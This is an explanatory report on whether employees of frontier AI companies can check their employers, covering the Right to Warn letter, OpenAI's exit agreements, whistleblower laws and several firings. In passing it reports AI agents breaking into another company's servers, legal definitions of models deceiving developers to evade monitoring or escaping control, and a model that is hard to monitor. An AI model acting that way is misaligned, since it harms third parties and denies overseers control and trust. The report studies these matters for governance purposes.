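# Employees of frontier AI companies as a check on their employers

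## Why would employees be a check on AI developers, and what did the "Right to Warn" letter ask for?

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general AI models. Courts, regulators and journalists can hold these companies to account, as can outside evaluators such as METR, which test a company's models or investigate its incidents. Employees are another possible check. An employee who thinks a model is dangerous can object to it, refuse to work on it or tell someone outside the company. The best-known argument for relying on employees is *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, usually called the Right to Warn letter, which 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published on 4 June 2024.

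### What employees know, and what they can do about it

The argument starts from the fact that employees know things about their company's models that outsiders don't. A developer knows how its model did in tests for dangerous abilities, how long the testers had and which safeguards failed, while outsiders mostly know what the company chooses to publish. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by an expert group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened, compares AI labs with tobacco and oil companies in this respect. ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming with an accuracy of 63 to 83 per cent while the company publicly described such projections as uncertain. The comparison supports the claim that insiders know more, but gives less reason to expect them to share what they know. According to the report, litigation brought the tobacco evidence into the open after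 decades.

In AI, the gap is probably widest for models that no customer has used yet. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), companies run advanced systems internally, sometimes for a long time before release, and no governance of that use existed in April 2025. The law has changed a little since then. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) explains that California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use, and that New York's RAISE Act requires confidential quarterly summaries of internal-use risk. Neither law existed when the 13 signatories wrote their letter.

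An employee who learns of a danger can object internally, go to the board, report to a regulator, warn the public, resign, or join colleagues in a petition or strike. A whistleblower is a current or former worker who reports wrongdoing or danger at an organisation to someone able to act on it.

Reporting works through information, and one person with one document may be enough. Resigning and collective action work through bargaining power, the ability to harm the other side if it refuses to agree. AI researchers have had an unusual amount of bargaining power. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) attributes this to high demand for a small supply of talent, at a time when specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. It quotes DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who advised researchers to "vote with their feet" because there were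 not enough of them to go around. In 2018, after about 3,000 Google employees had signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract with the US Department of Defense, Google announced that it would not renew the contract.

Belfield added, however, that success had also depended on a coherent shared culture, and even scarce workers cannot bargain as a group if they disagree with one another. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) reports some non-academic evidence that large AI companies have since taken on more military work with less resistance from staff.

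The Right to Warn letter relies almost entirely on sharing information. Eight of its 13 signatories had already left their companies, and none threatened to strike.

### The argument of the letter

The letter runs to about a page, and its reasoning is easier to test when set out in steps. In paraphrase:

1. Advanced AI carries serious risks, from deeper inequality and misinformation to the loss of control of autonomous systems and possibly human extinction. The companies themselves acknowledge this.
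2. Scientists, policymakers and the public could help to reduce these risks, but companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and bespoke structures of corporate governance will not change that.
3. Companies hold a great deal of non-public information about their systems' abilities, safeguards and risks. They have only weak obligations to share some of it with governments and none to share it with civil society, and not all of them will volunteer it.
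4. So long as effective government oversight is missing, current and former employees are therefore "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public".
5. Employees cannot do this safely. Confidentiality agreements, contracts that forbid sharing a company's non-public information, stop them from taking concerns to anyone but the company. Ordinary whistleblower law covers illegal activity, while many AI risks are not yet regulated. Some also fear retaliation, that is, punishment for speaking up, such as dismissal, demotion or loss of pay or shares.
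6. Companies should therefore commit themselves to four principles that make it safe.

The fourth step is a fairly modest claim. The signatories wrote that employees are "among the few" who can hold AI companies accountable, so journalists and evaluators could also do so. They also tied the claim to the absence of government oversight, so it weakens as governments pass laws to provide it.

OpenAI's history complicates the second step. The company had such a bespoke structure, a nonprofit board with the power to dismiss the chief executive, and in November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman. He was back within five days, after the vast majority of employees had threatened to quit, as Casey Newton recounts in Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024). The structure failed, as the signatories say such structures will, but it failed partly because employees opposed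 the board's decision.

The signatory Jacob Hilton illustrated the legal premise in step 5 with an example that *OpenAI #8* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2024) quotes in full. OpenAI had published a Preparedness Framework, a voluntary policy on how it would test its models for dangerous abilities. If commercial pressure left the testing team too little time to do the job, the company would have broken its promise, quite possibly without breaking any law. An employee who noticed would have, in Hilton's words, "no one to turn to but the company itself".

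Stephen Kohn, a whistleblower attorney, disputed this. He pointed out that about 45 states, including California, recognise public policy exceptions (Whistleblower Network News, *Open Letter from OpenAI Employees Highlights Concerns Around Oversight and Whistleblower Protections*, 2024). Kohn thinks these should protect an employee with a valid concern about a catastrophic impact, even where the conduct is lawful. If he is right, the signatories overstated the gap in protection. Still, employees would have to risk their careers by speaking before they knew how a court would read the exception. LawAI, a legal research institute, writes that the controversy helped convince some lawmakers that new legislation was necessary.

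### OpenAI's exit agreements and Kokotajlo's refusal

The letter grew out of a dispute over what employees sign when they leave. OpenAI paid its staff partly in units, which resemble shares. Departing employees normally expect to keep vested units, meaning those they have already earned. But in its standard exit letter, OpenAI (2024) told them that they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested units. The only benefit the release listed for employees was keeping these units.

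In exchange, the employee gave up a long list of legal claims, including claims for whistleblowing and retaliation, and agreed to keep the terms secret "now and forever". The employee also agreed to a non-disparagement clause, which, unlike a confidentiality agreement, forbids even true criticism of the company that reveals nothing confidential. If OpenAI could prove a breach, it could take back the equity and claim its legal fees. The release still let employees give information to state and federal agencies, but they waived any money they might receive from claims there.

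*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* argues that most people probably signed, since refusing could cost them millions of dollars. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, cites an estimate of more than 500 signers. Because the terms were secret, outsiders could not tell whether a former employee had no complaints or had agreed not to voice them.

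Daniel Kokotajlo, who had spent two years at OpenAI working on governance and forecasting, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly. He refused to sign the exit agreement, although he estimated that the equity at stake was about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. Press estimates of its value ranged from $1.7 million to $2 million. Refusing preserved his right to criticise the company, but he still wasn't free to tell what he knew because the confidentiality agreement from his first day continued to apply.

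He mentioned the sacrifice in an online comment on 11 May. On 17 May the journalist Kelsey Piper described the agreements in Vox. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes her report that even acknowledging the agreement existed violated it. Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been there, and that he had not known about it. Vox then reported, according to AIWI, that senior leaders including Altman had signed off on the provisions. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that on 23 May the company told former staff it would not cancel their vested units. It also reports that the company dropped the non-disparagement clause from future paperwork and released past employees from it, except where the promise was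 mutual. Kokotajlo kept his equity.

One refusal, once public, undid a company-wide policy in 12 days. This is evidence that one person's information can change what a frontier AI company does, though the policy concerned paperwork and OpenAI lost little by dropping it. A decision about whether to release a model would be harder to change.

OpenAI also still had some leverage. It was a private company, so employees could turn units into cash mainly through tender offers, which are sales that the company arranges. In at least two of these, former employees could sell up to $2 million worth and current employees up to $10 million, according to CNBC reporting that Mowshowitz quotes. If a company decides who may sell, it can hurt a critic financially by excluding them from a sale, without cancelling their units.

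It is also unclear whether the non-disparagement clause was the main reason most people stayed quiet. Beth Barnes of METR, who had signed OpenAI's release, wrote that financial penalties never affected her decisions. In her experience, confidentiality agreements mattered more, because they cover any criticism based on something seen inside the company. The labs' informal power also mattered more, since a lab could be less keen to collaborate with a critic or could make life harder for the critic's colleagues. She added that many researchers prefer to be neutral experts. If Barnes is right, OpenAI's reversal in May removed one of the smaller obstacles to speaking out, and the signatories had good reason to ask for more.

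### Who signed

Kokotajlo and Daniel Ziegler, a former OpenAI engineer, organised the letter, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. The signatories divide as follows.

| Employer and status | Signed by name | Signed anonymously |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, current | 0 | 4 |
| OpenAI, former | 5 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind, current | 1 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind, former | 1 | 0 |

The five former OpenAI employees who signed by name were Hilton, Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Ziegler. Ramana Kumar, who had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there, also signed by name. No current OpenAI employee did. Nanda explained that he had nothing to warn about at his current or former employers and wanted to show that the demand applied to every lab. So none of the named signatories was complaining about the company they worked for at the time. That fits the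 fear of retaliation that the letter describes, and shows how few current employees were willing to risk it.

Three prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter. Lawrence Lessig, a professor at Harvard Law School, was counsel to some of the signatories (Frazier, Lessig and Patja, 2024, *Larry Lessig on the Right to Warn of AI Dangers*). Lessig had earlier represented the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, and he offered to represent Kokotajlo for free after the Vox story. Soon after the letter appeared, he told Gazetteer SF that he had 15 former OpenAI employees as clients. He believed that California law treats vested equity as wages, which an employer cannot withhold to obtain a signature, but he said his clients still worried about liability if they spoke.

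### The four principles

In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders explains what each principle would mean in practice, mostly through an imaginary company, AICorp, and its employee Eve. He defines a risk-related concern as an argument that an AI system is causing harm or could cause it in future, whether or not anyone has broken a law. Confidential information is anything non-public about the company. Trade secrets and other intellectual property are a much smaller category of confidential information, consisting of technical knowledge that would let a competitor copy the system. Each principle covers a different kind of information, and the differences rest mostly on the distinction between intellectual property and other confidential information.

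The first principle covers public facts and personal opinions. Companies should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk-related concerns, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity. Saunders cites OpenAI's exit agreement as an example of bad practice.

The letter's second principle asks companies to set up a verifiably anonymous process for current and former employees to raise concerns, including confidential details, with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. In a good version of the hypothetical company AICorp, each report goes simultaneously to every director, to an official at a regulator such as the Federal Trade Commission if the matter is within its jurisdiction, and to a technical expert at a government body without regulatory powers. In a bad version, a hotline leads to a single director, who can work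 out who is calling and would rather avoid embarrassment. The independent organisation matters because it could tell the public that it has received several serious concerns without revealing the details.

Under the third principle, companies should have a culture in which employees are free to raise risk-related concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets. Saunders imagines a company that invites its staff to post every month about how safety work is going, "warts and all". The invitation achieves nothing if managers quietly reprimand anyone who posts something negative. He also counts it as bad practice when an employee uses the monthly post to attack her manager over something unrelated, and several of his other examples also describe abuse by employees.

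The fourth principle goes furthest because it covers all confidential information. Under it, companies should not retaliate against employees who publicly share such information about a risk after other processes have failed. Employees should first try an adequate anonymous process if one exists, but are otherwise free to go public. In the good example, Eve's report gets no reply within the 30 days AICorp's policy allows, so she talks to a reporter and discloses as little as possible. In the bad example, she ignores a working process and posts a rant on Twitter that gives away intellectual property.

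### Objections

OpenAI responded to the letter by pointing to its existing measures, including an anonymous integrity hotline, and said it agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". A company hotline alone does not satisfy the second principle, which also requires a route to regulators and to an independent body.

Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI whom Mowshowitz quotes at length, gave a more searching reply. He agreed that some form of whistleblower protection is necessary, but he objected to the fourth principle, which he thought would "give safety staff carte blanche to make disclosures at will", based only on their own judgement. Leaked secrets from a frontier lab can be dangerous. He also feared that the principle would damage trust inside the companies. Lab leaders had let staff talk openly about catastrophic risk on the understanding that nobody shared confidential information,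 and he expected product teams to stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings if those researchers reserved the right to go public later. He thought a narrower request, covering discussion of risk without confidential material, would have been enough.

"Carte blanche" overstates what the letter asks for. The signatories accept that employees should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and should first use an adequate process where one exists, and Saunders's rant on Twitter is an example of what they did not want to protect. Achiam's narrower request, which covers only non-confidential material, would leave out a good deal of useful information. Saunders imagines a company that openly says in internal discussions that it does not care whether its systems decide fairly. That fact is confidential but no use to a competitor, and Achiam's rule would keep it hidden.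 Most of what insiders can add to public debate is of this kind.

Part of the objection still holds, because under the fourth principle the employee decides, at least at first, whether a process is adequate and whether it has failed. A company that had not built the full process described in the second principle, including a route to regulators and an independent body, would have had to tolerate public disclosure immediately. Mowshowitz, who is sympathetic to the signatories, also concluded that the fourth principle goes too far. He doubted that any company's promise not to retaliate would be credible, and preferred that people break confidentiality only in extreme cases and accept the consequences.

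The evidence on trust is anecdotal. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied to Achiam that colleagues had brought her into launch discussions specifically to hear her ethical concerns, knowing that she might delay the launch. Achiam's own later conduct casts some doubt on his picture of a lab where staff speak freely. In October 2025, after a small nonprofit accused OpenAI of intimidating its critics, Achiam, by then the company's head of mission alignment, commented publicly. His comment began "At what is possibly a risk to my whole career", according to Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025).

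Other critics complained that the letter named no specific danger. Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, had expected warnings about AI but found a text about contracts, and in *The Open Letter* urged the signatories to take the risk and speak. Newton was more sympathetic but also noticed the lack of specifics. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in that day's New York Times story was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. The agreements they were protesting may well have barred the signatories from giving details, but that leaves outsiders unable to tell whether they had any to give. Kokotajlo himself weakened this defence when he said in a podcast interview that nobody needs OpenAI's internal secrets to see the danger. If he is right, employees mainly contribute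 credibility, and the case for disclosing secrets is weaker.

Saunders (2024) gave a better answer three months later in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*. He told a US Senate subcommittee that for long periods he and hundreds of other OpenAI engineers could have bypassed access controls and stolen the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. This claim is specific and serious, and an outsider could hardly have made it. He also said that the leaders of the Superalignment team, which was meant to find ways of controlling future systems, had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. Saunders asked Congress for a clear point of contact for insiders and legal protection for those who use it. He also asked for mandatory third-party testing, so even he did not want oversight to depend on employees alone.

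### What has to be true for employees to be a check

The four principles deal with whether employees can speak safely. For the claim in the letter to hold in a given case, that is one condition of four:

- **Employees must know of the danger.** Saunders knew about the weak access controls because he worked behind them. A flaw that nobody tested for has no such witness, and a small group can keep a decision from everyone else.
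- **They must be able to speak.** This depends on contracts, on the law, and on whether there is anyone outside the company who can receive a confidential report and understand it.
- **They must be willing to.** An employee may own a great deal of equity, trust the leadership, or think the danger exaggerated. No right to warn obliges anybody to use it.
- **Speaking must have an effect.** In 2023, while still at OpenAI, Kokotajlo told Altman that the company should "pivot to safety". By Kokotajlo's account Altman claimed to agree, and nothing much changed.

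## Can an employee report a danger without being punished?

An employee in California who tells her employer or the government about a dangerous AI model now has some legal protection from retaliation, but she has very little if she tells an outside evaluator or a journalist. When the Right to Warn letter appeared in June 2024, no law in force dealt specifically with whistleblowers at AI companies. California has since passed one, an older EU law now covers breaches of the EU's AI Act, and US senators have proposed a federal law.

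### California's SB 53

SB 53 became law in September 2025. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It places heavier duties on "large" developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. In January 2026 only xAI and OpenAI had publicly crossed the computing threshold, and only OpenAI counted as large, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. The list is probably longer now.

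California's general whistleblower statute gave any employee the right to report that her company had broken the law long before SB 53. SB 53 added new legal duties for AI developers, and an employee can now report her company if she has reasonable cause to believe it has breached one of them. A large developer must follow the framework it publishes for managing catastrophic risk, and it must not make materially false or misleading statements about that risk. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

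Only a "covered employee" is protected when reporting a danger that breaks no law. The term means someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Under the definitions in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, these incidents include a loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. LawAI thinks "covered employee" probably includes most employees whose work relates to safety, but a court could limit it to the few people assigned to catastrophic risk. Contractors have no protection, although companies often hire them to test models for dangers. An analysis for a California Assembly committee lists their removal among the changes made to the bill.

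The danger must also be very large. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, resulting from a catastrophic risk. That is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only some causes count:

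- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight
- a model's escape from the control of its developer or user

A cyberattack that a person orders a model to carry out does not qualify, however large. New York's general whistleblower law, by comparison, protects reports of significant harm to even one person. LawAI worries that the high threshold will discourage reporting, because the harm from a new kind of risk is hard to calculate.

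A covered employee may report to California's Attorney General or a federal authority. Within the company, she may report to someone with authority over her or to another covered employee who has the authority to investigate or correct the problem. Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and share reports and its responses with officers and directors every quarter, except any officer or director accused in the report.

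An employee can use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but SB 53 protects her from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. LawAI points out that someone could use the channel properly, lose her anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if her employer punishes her.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Under the text that FindLaw reproduces, she must show that her report was probably a contributing factor in what the company did to her. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. If she wins, the court can award her legal fees. She can also ask for a temporary order against the company while the case continues, and the court must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues when it decides whether to grant one. The lawsuit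 is the main deterrent, because the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation.

### Securities law, the federal bill and the EU

OpenAI staff had already tried an older law in mid-2024, when whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that the company's non-disclosure agreements were "illegally restrictive". Securities rules forbid companies to impede people from reporting possible violations to the SEC, even if no one has yet tried to report one. In a letter to Altman, Senator Charles Grassley (2024) asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive provisions, how many employees had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had granted it. Requiring permission could deter employees from contacting a regulator even if the company always granted it, because they would first have to identify themselves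 to their employer. The complaint shows that older law can apply to contracts that silence staff, but it offers less help to someone worried about a dangerous model, because the danger may not involve any breach of securities law.

Grassley and five other senators, three Republicans and three Democrats in all, introduced a broader bill in May 2025. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, numbered S. 1792, would cover current and former employees and contractors at any employer engaged in commerce, without a threshold for computing power or revenue. They could report two kinds of problem:

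- An "AI security vulnerability" is a failure or lapse in security that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI.
- An "AI violation" is a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

The bill therefore sets no minimum number of deaths, and the whistleblower needs only a reasonable belief that the problem is real. She could report it to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, any member of Congress, or someone at the company with the authority to act.

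Under the bill, an employee who faced retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department reached no final decision within 180 days, she could take the case to a federal court and a jury. If she won, she would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation including legal fees. No contract could waive these rights or delay them with an arbitration clause, so the part of OpenAI's old exit agreement in which departing staff gave up retaliation claims would have been unenforceable. But Congress has not passed the bill, which the Senate referred to a committee when it was introduced.

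From 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act. The directive works through national laws and protects contractors, shareholders and job applicants as well as employees. It also protects relatives who might suffer retaliation at work, which LawAI thinks would matter in the Bay Area, where both spouses often work in AI. Unlike SB 53 or the federal bill, it sometimes protects people who go public. They must usually have reported to an authority that then failed to act in time, or have reason to believe that the danger is imminent. However, the directive does not cover dangers that breach no EU law.

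### What the companies promise

Companies can promise more than the law requires, as the Right to Warn signatories asked them to. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded seven AI companies in its AI Safety Index of July 2025 and found that only OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy in full. OpenAI published it in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. The policy offers staff an anonymous hotline and forbids retaliation against those who report in good faith.

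The companies have moved furthest on the first of the letter's four principles, the freedom to criticise. OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement clause in May 2024. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing catastrophic risk, committed the company not to use such clauses in ways that discourage staff from raising safety concerns publicly. It also let staff report breaches of the policy anonymously.

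Anonymous reporting, the second principle, is only partly in place. SB 53 now requires large developers to pass reports to their directors, but neither company's policy provided the independent recipient the signatories wanted. Neither company adopted the fourth principle, on making confidential information public. The third principle, an open culture, is hard to judge from a written policy, and OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026 are better evidence.

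### A skipped test

A researcher at a large developer in California might learn that, to meet a launch date, managers released a model without testing whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Her company's published framework promises this test for each new model. The situation is realistic, since the Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI's safety team had sped through testing of GPT-4o to meet a May launch date. Grassley's letter cites employees who said the company had "squeezed" its safety protocols.

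Today, skipping the test would probably break SB 53, because the law requires a large developer to follow its own framework. The researcher can report this without being a covered employee or showing that anyone is in danger. So for the most important promises, California has largely closed the gap that Jacob Hilton described in 2024.

The gap remains if the company made the promise only in an internal plan, or if its revenue is below $500 million. She would then be protected only if she is a covered employee and has reasonable cause to believe that the model poses a catastrophic danger. But her complaint is that the company didn't run the test that would have shown whether it does. The federal bill would set a lower threshold but have a similar weakness, since she would need a reasonable belief that the company had failed to respond to a substantial danger.

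Whether each law would protect her also depends on whom she tells:

| Whom she tells | California, if the company broke SB 53 | California, if it broke no law | Federal bill, if passed | EU, if the company broke the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Yes | Only if she is a covered employee and the danger is catastrophic | Yes, if she reasonably believes there is a substantial danger | Yes |
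| A regulator | Yes | Only if she is a covered employee and the danger is catastrophic | Yes, if she reasonably believes there is a substantial danger | Yes |
| An outside evaluator | No | No | No | Not usually |
| A journalist | No | No | No | Only if the authorities fail to act or in an emergency |

An outside evaluator such as METR could judge better than most officials whether the missing test mattered. But neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects an employee who confides in an evaluator, because it is a private organisation. She may talk to one if her job requires it, but then she depends on her employer's permission and its view of how much she was allowed to share. SB 53 doesn't protect evaluators from retaliation either. In California, an employee who goes to a journalist can try to rely on the public policy exceptions that Stephen Kohn described.

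### Leopold Aschenbrenner

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team and was one of the few employees who had not signed the November 2023 letter. By his account, he wrote an internal memo arguing that the company did too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its key secrets. After a security incident, he sent the memo to members of the board, and the company gave him a warning for it. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. He says he was told that the memo was a major reason he was fired rather than warned again.

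OpenAI's official reason for firing Aschenbrenner was a leak. Aschenbrenner said this was a brainstorming document on safety and security, which he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback after removing anything sensitive. In his account, as Mowshowitz retells it, a team had gone through all his communications to find it. The company also objected to his conversations with outsiders, including a think tank, about his view that advanced AI would probably become a government project. He said such conversations were normal at OpenAI and that several dozen former colleagues had confirmed this. Mowshowitz concluded that if the account is true and complete, the leak was at best a pretext.

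An OpenAI spokeswoman told The New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his separation. She said the company disagreed with his description of its security, and that it had dealt with the incident and told the board about it before he joined. The document has not been published, so outsiders cannot check whether it contained anything a reasonable employer would have wanted to keep secret.

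Aschenbrenner had little legal protection. California's general statute covered only reports of lawbreaking, and weak security is not in itself illegal. SB 53 would help him today only if he could link the weakness to a catastrophic danger or a breach of the company's framework. The federal bill fits his case much better because it defines a security vulnerability as a lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI. He would still have to persuade the Department of Labor or a court that OpenAI fired him because of the memo.

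### The October 2026 firings

OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang around the start of October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers in July. Korbak was also the technical point of contact for METR, which examined the incident at OpenAI's request. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

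Each of them described a different reason for the dismissal. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni heard that he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting, and said she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it.

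On 8 October they published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. They denied being the source of an article in The Information about how hard it was to monitor OpenAI's new Astra model, and said that their firings were making colleagues afraid to speak. They also feared that OpenAI would use the dispute to end or restrict METR's work. So far it has not, and in November it announced formal access for METR and other evaluators.

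OpenAI says an investigation found that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company told NPR that each had broken its rules more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes a company statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". In an internal memo, a research leader "strongly" agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter and added, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

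Later reports were more specific about the suspicion. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) describes suspected leaks of model designs to an outside expert over the messaging app Signal. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, a safety organisation that had worked with METR on the Hugging Face investigation. Using disappearing messages is weak evidence of a leak, because many people use them routinely, and it makes it harder for either side to prove what the chats contained.

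OpenAI has good reasons to guard its model designs, and an employee's interest in safety does not excuse leaking them. The company also had more cause for alarm because police had recently arrested one of its engineers for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. But it has not told the public what the three fired researchers shared, with whom, or which rules they broke. Outsiders also don't know whether OpenAI treats similar conduct by other staff the same way. Without this information, they cannot tell whether it fired the researchers for leaking secrets or for working too closely with its critics.

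In a Fortune commentary, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026) argue that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then fired people for allegedly doing so. The firings came two days after OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord that included a commitment to work with an independent evaluator. The three writers are advocates who help AI whistleblowers, and their argument assumes a reason for the firings that OpenAI denies. Still, the timing shows why other employees might draw the same conclusion.

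SB 53 applies to OpenAI, and all three researchers could plausibly count as covered employees. But they would have to show that they had made a protected report and that it contributed to their dismissal. Talking to METR or Greenblatt does not qualify, so even if a court accepted Korbak's account of why OpenAI fired him, SB 53 would not protect the conversations in question. Concerns raised with managers could qualify if they pointed to a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53. According to Koch, Balesni had worked with executives and the board on a commitment to keep AI reasoning comprehensible, but arguing for a commitment may not count as reporting a danger. If any of the three could link a protected report to the firing, OpenAI would have to prove its case by clear and convincing evidence, and the findings of its investigation might become public.

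No lawsuit by the three had become public by early December 2026. Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman on 29 October and called the three "apparent whistleblowers". They asked him to promise not to fire people who share safety information, and to explain by 13 November what the researchers had shared and why this justified dismissal. The letter also mentioned an earlier warning. According to Constantin, months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees had told executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing, and executives replied that the tests had to move fast.

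California sued OpenAI in November over the attack itself. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not its whistleblower rules. A retaliation claim against another company, xAI, may reach a judge first. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* reports that a former engineer has sued in a California state court, alleging that xAI fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety and discriminatory bias in its chatbot, Grok.

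## What does the November 2023 letter for Altman's return show?

Legal protection helps only employees who want to oppose their employer. In November 2023, in the largest test of what OpenAI's staff wanted, nearly all of them sided with Altman against the board.

### Five days in November

OpenAI's nonprofit board had a duty to the company's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all humanity, and its independent directors held no equity. On Friday 17 November, four directors dismissed Sam Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and the three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. OpenAI (2023) gave one reason in its announcement, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board also removed Greg Brockman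 as its chairman, and he resigned from the company the same day.

By Sunday night the board had replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, then hired Altman and Brockman to start a new research team. On Monday OpenAI's employees circulated their letter, threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board appointed two new independent directors, reinstated Altman and Brockman, and resigned. Microsoft had offered a job to every employee who wanted to leave (Wolfe 2023, *OpenAI Basically Unionizes*), so the threat carried little risk of unemployment.

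The published totals differ mainly because people kept signing. An early count on Monday was 505 of about 700 employees, and The New York Times then published a list of 702 names. On Tuesday Wolfe, whose husband had signed, reported 749 out of 770. Another common figure is 745 out of 770. By either of the last two counts, about 97 per cent signed and 21 or 25 people did not.

By 22 November Altman was chief executive again, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever had left the board. The staff did not get everything they demanded. D'Angelo stayed, Altman and Brockman did not regain their board seats, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct. The investigators, from the law firm WilmerHale, concluded in March 2024 that his behaviour "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board.

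### The case against relying on employees

A sceptic can make a strong case from these events that AI researchers have great bargaining power but use it in a crisis to support their boss. OpenAI's directors had no financial stake in the company, owed a duty to humanity and could dismiss the chief executive. When they did, the staff forced them to reverse the decision within five days. The company officially put its mission above profit, and some of its employees had joined specifically to make AI safe. Yet the one time almost all of them acted together, they defeated the board that was meant to restrain the company. The effect may also last, since every later board knows that dismissing a popular chief executive could lead most of the staff to leave.

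Former OpenAI board members Toner and McCauley concluded that self-governance like OpenAI's "will not suffice", even with every advantage, as quoted in Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*.

The board never asked the staff to choose between Altman and safety. Emmett Shear, the interim CEO, denied that the board had dismissed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Using the letter to predict how employees would act in a dispute over a dangerous model therefore requires knowing why they signed it.

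### Money

Many employees were about to become rich. Investors had valued OpenAI at $29 billion in April 2023, and by September the company was exploring a tender offer at $80 billion to $90 billion, according to Fortune (2023). In November, the investment firm Thrive Capital was leading the sale at a valuation of $86 billion. Units worth $1 million in April were now worth about $3 million on paper, and their owners would soon be able to sell some of them. The Information reported that Altman's dismissal had put the sale at risk. The sale went ahead after he returned.

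The threat to leave also reinforced itself. If most of the staff moved to Microsoft, the units held by employees who stayed would lose most of their value. Each new signature made this more likely if the board refused, which gave the remaining employees another reason to want Altman back.

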